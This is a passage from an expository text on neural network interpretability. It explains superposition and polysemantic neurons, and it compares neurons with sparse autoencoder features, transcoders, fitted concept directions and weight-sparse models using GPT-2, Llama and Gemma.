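Elhage and colleagues found similar sharing in a network trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 ReLU neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, but some represented several when the features were sparser. Neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic even then. The researchers also noticed that many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, while weaker ones would come from a mixture. This may be why GPT-2 neurons often seem to respond to a single feature in their top-activating examples but to several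 at weaker activations.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat sharing as a budgeting problem. They define a feature's *capacity* as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and one that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or 2.5, so each feature gets 0.4 of a dimension. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, and the pentagon reaches that limit, since 5 × 0.4 = 2.

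How best to divide the capacity budget depends on how much the loss would fall if a feature got slightly more capacity. If this marginal benefit differs between two features that share dimensions, the network can lower its loss by moving capacity to the one with the larger benefit. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above this shared value at full capacity, and it gets nothing if its marginal benefit is below that value even at zero capacity.

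Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a small network with quadratic neurons, whose task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Let v be a feature's weight in that sum, k the kurtosis of the feature values (a measure of how much they consist of rare large values), and λ a threshold set by the total budget. A feature shares dimensions if

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

In the quadratic network, features share dimensions if their importance falls within a certain range. A feature above the range gets its own dimension, and one below it gets none. The width of the range depends on the features' kurtosis, k. For features that are nonzero with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when they are nonzero, k is 9/(5p). If these features are active 10% of the time, the most important feature that shares can be about 8.5 times as important as the least important one that does.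 At 1%, the ratio is about 90. If they are active at least 60% of the time, none of them share. These thresholds are specific to the quadratic network, but versions with ReLU and GELU neurons showed the same general pattern in experiments.

If GPT-2 follows the same pattern, it should have clean neurons for common, useful features such as punctuation, and shared neurons for rare ones. The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found, such as those for commas and single letters, fit this prediction. The support is fairly weak, because comparing activations across copies of the model is itself more likely to detect common features.

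Features don't share neurons at random. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy network tended to represent features that often occur together as directions at right angles, and to let features that rarely occur together overlap. This complicates the argument that neurons which recur in separately trained models are probably monosemantic. The models learn from the same text, in which the same features rarely occur together, so more than one model could learn a neuron that mixes the same features.

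### Sharing without a shortage of neurons

A neuron may come to carry unrelated features even when there is no shortage of neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen by accident. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report of the same work, uses a network much like the toy one, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations.

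The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, while learning strengthens each weight in proportion to its current size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature is left with roughly the neuron that happened to suit it best at the start. Two features have the same best neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. In half of these cases their weights have opposite signs, so that one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output keeps them apart, and nothing in training separates them. With n features, one should expect about

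(n²/2) × (1/m) × (1/2) = n²/(4m)

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 such neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers of these sizes and sizes in between agreed well with it. To bring the expected number below one, the layer would need over 16,000 neurons.

The remedy depends on why features share a neuron. Adding neurons until there is one for each feature would remove the need for superposition, but many features would still share neurons by accident. For those cases, the report suggests splitting a shared neuron into two slightly different copies and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

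It isn't clear how often this happens in GPT-2. None of the toy network's training examples contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did no harm. Developers also rarely use that penalty when training language models. More importantly, the toy neurons could have strongly negative activations, but a GPT-2 neuron's activation can't go below about −0.17, so two features can't share it by using opposite signs. Two features could still share a neuron harmlessly if the rest of the text showed which one was present, as it would for a neuron that fires on French poetry and on error messages in computer code.

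The third possibility is that GPT-2 has few enough features to give each one a separate direction, but these directions don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two features in a layer of two neurons have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other because their directions are at right angles. The sum of the two activations gives the strength of the first feature, and their difference gives the strength of the second.

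*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats polysemantic neurons as a trivial result of this kind of change of axes. That is reasonable for the residual stream but less so for MLP neurons, where one has to explain why the nonlinearity didn't lead training to align features with individual neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, mentions random noise during training, such as dropout, as another possible cause, because it may encourage a network to spread each feature redundantly over several neurons.

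A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition. Ablation can't prove it either, because zeroing one neuron in the rotated example halves the signal for both features and abolishes neither, just as in the example with four neurons. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining superposition without mentioning neurons. Their definition requires that each feature's direction overlap with at least one other's, and that a single decoder be able to recover all the features to a given accuracy. The rotated pair fails the first condition. Applying the definition to GPT-2 requires knowing the directions of its features, which researchers are still trying to find. Some neurons may also look polysemantic only because they respond to a word with several meanings, as Ait Hou and Hwa showed.

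### What is known about GPT-2

The toy experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, that rare features make it more likely, and that a network can compute with features that share neurons. Several outside groups, including researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the basic results. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network with equally important features and distinguishes three regimes: no superposition, superposition with some features left out, and superposition of all features.

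The argument for superposition is quite strong for GPT-2's residual stream, because the 3,072 value vectors in each MLP layer of GPT-2 small can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. Even if every neuron were perfectly monosemantic and represented a different feature, the residual stream would still have superposition.

Superposition among the neurons themselves requires a layer to represent more features than it has neurons (3,072). This seems likely because far more than 3,072 people, places and phrases could help predict the next word, and most are very rare. But nobody has counted GPT-2's features or knows what share of its polysemantic neurons comes from superposition rather than accident or misalignment.

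Counting features may not make sense. The toy model assumes a definite list of features, each with a fixed direction. In the year-comparison task, GPT-2 small could instead represent a war's start year as a position along a smooth curve. A researcher could then divide the curve into ten features or a hundred, and that choice would affect how much superposition the layer appeared to have.

A network could also store features without giving them separate directions. Elhage and colleagues describe packing two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. The first decimal place holds a rounded version of one number, and the later places hold the other. For example, 0.37 and 0.5 would become 0.35, because 0.37 rounds down to 0.3 and the 5 goes in the next place. They doubt that models use such schemes widely, because the original numbers would be hard to recover with layers that mostly multiply and add.

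Some evidence supports the assumption of fixed directions. Researchers trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello and found that nonlinear probes could classify the piece on a square as black or white but linear probes couldn't, which looked like a counterexample. Chris Olah, one of the toy model's developers, suggested that the network might be using a different set of linear features. Nanda then found that linear probes worked well when trained to classify pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Olah's suggestion could easily have been wrong, so Nanda's result is good evidence for linear features in that network. It also shows that researchers can miss a linear feature by probing for the wrong concept.

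### An attempt to train superposition away

If shared neurons come from training, a different design might produce fewer of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the GELU in transformers of up to about 50 billion parameters with a function in which the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest inputs, and each input is multiplied by its weight. For four neurons, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This preserves features that use one neuron and mostly removes features spread over many.

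The change seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. They may have performed worse because models rely on superposition, though the new function could also have made training harder for other reasons. Adding layer normalization straight after the SoLU restored normal performance.

To measure interpretability, evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model:

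| Model size | Ordinary model | With SoLU and normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The improvement in the smaller models is too consistent to be chance. In the largest model, it is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Normalization without SoLU produced about half of the improvement in the 16-layer model, the only size on which it was tested.

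Unfortunately, the normalization that rescued performance may also have let superposition back in. If SoLU has shrunk all of a layer's activations, normalization makes them large again. Mathematically, the sum that the softmax divides by cancels out:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · eˣ)

A feature spread over many neurons can pass through the SoLU as a set of tiny activations, which the normalization that follows scales back up to a useful size. Elhage and colleagues studied the activations before normalization, where these features are easy to overlook. They report theoretical and experimental evidence that features pass through in this way, and suspect that SoLU makes some features easier to find by hiding others. They still considered the tradeoff worthwhile because they could understand more neurons than before.

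They later lost confidence in the measure. Evaluators saw only each neuron's strongest activations, so a design that encourages large activations to correspond to a single feature can improve the score even if smaller activations still mix several features.

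## Comparisons of neurons with other units of analysis

A list of single neurons describes a feature poorly if the feature involves several neurons, whether through superposition or because its direction doesn't line up with the neuron axes. Researchers have therefore tried other units, including dictionaries learned from a model's activations and directions fitted to a named concept. They have also trained new models whose neurons should be easier to interpret.

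### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes a vector of activations x, such as those of all the neurons in a layer at one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use this version:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Item i has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a direction dᵢ of length 1, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vector b and the numbers cᵢ are learned constants. Training minimizes

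loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes activity, so the SAE learns to use few items at a time. Researchers call these items *SAE features*, although the model itself may not use them.

In the earlier example of six features on four neurons, an ideal SAE would have one item for each pair of neurons. It would describe an insult as one active item instead of two neurons that each have three meanings. The SAE is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each item means.

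Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096. One neuron in the transformer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE features they examined were much more specific. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing this feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

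Looking at neurons one at a time would not have revealed the Arabic feature. Its direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it fires on a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second copy of the transformer with different starting weights contained a very similar feature (r = 0.91).

Arabic script was chosen as the example because it is easy to check automatically. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) reports a fairer comparison of 100 random SAE features with 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. The features were significantly easier to interpret on average.

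### What the dictionary costs

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, partly because of the penalty on activity. Suppose only one feature is present, with strength a, and the SAE has the right direction for it. If the SAE assigns it activation f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0. Some newer SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the most active features.

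These reconstruction errors can impair the model's recall of facts. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, replaced the residual stream at a city's name with an SAE's reconstruction of it, then tested whether GPT-2 small could still name the city's country or continent. At layer 5, the best of four public SAEs preserved about 90% of the model's knowledge, and the others preserved 61% to 86%. At layer 1, the best preserved 95%, but one of the others preserved almost nothing.

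SAEs can also divide a concept inconveniently. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features replace one general feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes separate features for the apostrophes in words like "don't" and in words like "I'll".

In *feature absorption*, a general feature stops firing in cases that a narrower one covers. The penalty on total activation encourages this. Suppose a token has two properties, Arabic script and the prefix "al-", each with strength 1 and with directions at right angles. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or 1.41, so its penalty is lower. The general Arabic feature can then stay off. Bricken and colleagues found a similar gap. Their main Arabic feature did not fire on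 "al-" in five examples where another Arabic feature did, so anyone monitoring only the main feature would have missed those examples.

Some SAE features also fail to separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. In public SAEs for GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 32% of the features active on ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses. Increasing the dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 features made almost no difference. Many of these features may simply represent the word itself, but one of their main examples can't, because it fires on 232 different ambiguous words, including "church" and "kick", and on 47.5% of all inputs.

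Good interpretability scores don't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built comparison SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did about as well at probing and editing. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

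### Circuits of neurons and circuits of SAE features

SAEs might still be worth using despite these drawbacks if they could describe a behaviour with far fewer parts than neurons can. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 to test it.

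Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one. To test a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measured m again. They also did the reverse, replacing only the units in C:

faithfulness = (m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

completeness = (m with everything except C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

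A perfect circuit has a *faithfulness* of 1, because it preserves the behaviour by itself, and a *completeness* of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the behaviour. Despite its name, a lower completeness score is better. Both scores are needed because some neurons can act as backups for others. If either of two neurons is enough for a behaviour, a circuit containing just one has a perfect faithfulness of 1 but the worst possible completeness, also 1. Adding the second neuron lowers completeness to 0.

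About 200 MLP activations gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, roughly matching SAEs trained on the MLP layers' outputs. Each neuron counted as a separate candidate at each token, so a six-token input has about 2.8 million candidates.

Neurons did much better here than in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of MLP outputs as their "neurons". Circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large. This is likely because a neuron's value vector usually has nonzero entries in nearly every output coordinate, so preserving one neuron's contribution can require thousands of coordinates.

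The other choice was the method for ranking units. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features, and switching to RelP eliminated the difference. RelP can overlook neurons that act through normalization, but Arora and colleagues tested the chosen circuits by ablation in the original model. A bad circuit could not have scored well because of poor rankings, though they could have made the circuits larger than necessary.

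The pattern was similar with integrated gradients in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, where neurons came close to SAEs. In the smaller model, SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features gave circuits of about the same size.

The evidence that 200 neurons do subject-verb agreement is limited. The test sentences came from the same templates used to choose the circuits, and attention heads kept working normally while the researchers ablated neurons. Real text has more varied sentence structures and might require many more neurons.

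### Why a small circuit can still have mixed neurons

A circuit's size doesn't indicate what its neurons do on other text. In the example with four neurons, two are enough to represent insults, so the circuit for insults is very small. But each of those two neurons also responds to two other topics. The circuit appears specific to insults only because none of the test sentences mention cricket or recipes.

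In Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits, one neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for an agreement task. Another, in layer 30, activates positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. The circuit shows that this neuron matters for agreement, but "plural neuron" would describe it poorly.

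Single neurons can still have clear effects. When Llama had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues found one neuron in layer 23 that seemed to promote capitals. Changing its activation made the model name the state instead in most of 50 examples. The circuit for the question about Dallas had 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer.

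Picking 23 of 257 neurons leaves most of the circuit unexplained. A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the grouping of neurons that respond to the same input tokens and affect the same outputs, so people have to interpret groups rather than individual neurons.

This comparison did not include GPT-2. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, which Llama and Gemma have but GPT-2 doesn't, may let a model hold more features without needing larger circuits. If so, the match between neurons and SAEs could be weaker in GPT-2. Testing this would take little work, since SAEs for GPT-2 small are public.

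### Learned features that copy neurons

A *transcoder* resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' neurons and found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3, such features accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

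Features that matched neurons were also more likely to recur across training runs. When a transcoder with a million features was trained twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 features recurred, and nearly half of those matched neurons. The other features may still be meaningful, however. Many features in this type of transcoder had barely moved from their random starting values, so training may have failed to find useful directions that do exist.

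Learned features still had a clear advantage for rare phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features and neurons that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but almost none fired most strongly on the phrase they were chosen to detect. The best transcoder features did so for 76% of phrases. As with other rare concepts, a high AUROC doesn't show what a neuron mainly represents.

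Neurons were as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the test used only each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range. Results like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet are therefore compatible with neurons that have one clear main meaning and a mixture of others at lower activations.

### Directions fitted to a concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind may not need a dictionary. They can fit a single direction d to labelled examples and use its dot product with the activation vector x, d · x, as a measure of the concept. The simplest choice of d is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. A linear probe, like the one Lee and colleagues trained for toxicity, also gives a direction.

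A direction can combine evidence too weak to notice in any single neuron. Suppose a concept raises the activations of 400 neurons by a tenth of a standard deviation each. Any one of them would rank a text with the concept above one without it in only 53% of pairs. If the neurons otherwise vary independently, their sum has a Cohen's d of 0.1 × √400, or 2, and ranks 92% of pairs correctly. Real neurons are not independent, and even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair would reduce this to about 74%, which is still much better than any single neuron.

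Directions are also convenient for steering, as in the toxicity experiments. Instead of adding or subtracting a fixed amount of d, a researcher can remove whatever the residual stream contains along it. If d has length 1, the change is

x ← x − (d · x)d

Using a direction doesn't require knowing which neurons wrote the concept into the residual stream, so it doesn't explain how the model computed the concept. A direction can also capture any other difference between the two sets of examples used to find it, and a concept such as refusal may need several directions.

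Chaudhary and Geiger compared directions with other units in GPT-2 small. They tried to change what the model represents about a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse, by copying part of the residual stream from a prompt about another city. The score is the average accuracy on the two questions, and these are the results at layer 5:

| What they copied | Score |
|---|---|
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 72–73% |
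| Features of the best SAE | 70% |
| Features of the other three SAEs | 39–64% |
| Learned directions | 94–96% |

The learned directions clearly separate the two facts, but the method trained them on exactly this task, and the test reused the same 40 cities. The "country" part also covers about two thirds of the 768 dimensions, so it is more like a large subspace than a single direction.

The tie between coordinates and the best SAE may mean only that both failed. The researchers copied 88% of the coordinates to change the country, and the model then got the continent right only 49% of the time. Copying the whole vector would also change the country, and the continent would still be right whenever both cities were on the same continent. These coordinates are also not MLP neurons, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about MLP neurons.

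### Models trained with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models to have simpler units instead of searching for better units in an existing model. Their models resemble GPT-2 in design but learned only from Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 weights in the sparsest models. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream can't easily take part in features spread over many of them.

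One study tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that could reach an average loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer, with all other units fixed at their averages. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

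One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has only 12 nodes (neurons and other channels) and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another has positive activations for double marks and negative ones for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

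A second circuit, which closes nested lists, averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparsity greatly reduces capability. For a model of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the work, acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

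Some neurons in the sparse models still have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues give one reason why restricting a network may not prevent this. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that token perfectly but must split its probability evenly among the other three tokens in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The neuron that fires in two contexts gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

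The method researchers use to find circuits is also a problem, because it can assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse ones usually have smaller circuits. But the method also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The circuit for the real task, predicting "he" or "she", had about ten.

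In another of Drori's tests, the full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people in a sentence had the same gender. Many of the circuits extracted from it almost never chose the right pronoun in such sentences, although they worked on the sentences used to find them. Drori set the activations of units outside the circuit to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. These results cast doubt on the search method more than on sparse training.

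It isn't clear how much sparse models can reveal about GPT-2 itself. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations. In two examples, changing a meaningful unit in the sparse model had the expected effect in the ordinary one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 further trained to make its attention sparse. On two tasks, its most important attention heads overlapped with the original model's by only about 40% to 50%, so a sparse model may perform a task differently from the original.

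### Which unit suits which question

The best unit depends on what a researcher wants to know:

| Question | Most suitable unit | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does this text contain a known concept? | A direction fitted to labelled examples | Whether it still works on new kinds of text |
| Which parts of the MLP layers produce this output? | Neurons, ranked by estimated effect | Faithfulness and completeness on new prompts |
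| What does the model represent that nobody thought to look for? | SAE features | Whether they beat random baselines and recur when the SAE is retrained |
| How could a transformer do this task, step by step? | Neurons in a weight-sparse model | Whether the full model uses the same circuit |

A direction is usually the easiest unit to start with for someone who wants to change GPT-2's behaviour, because they can use it regardless of how many neurons contribute to it. If they also need to know where the behaviour comes from, they can then look for neurons whose value vectors point in that direction and ablate them.
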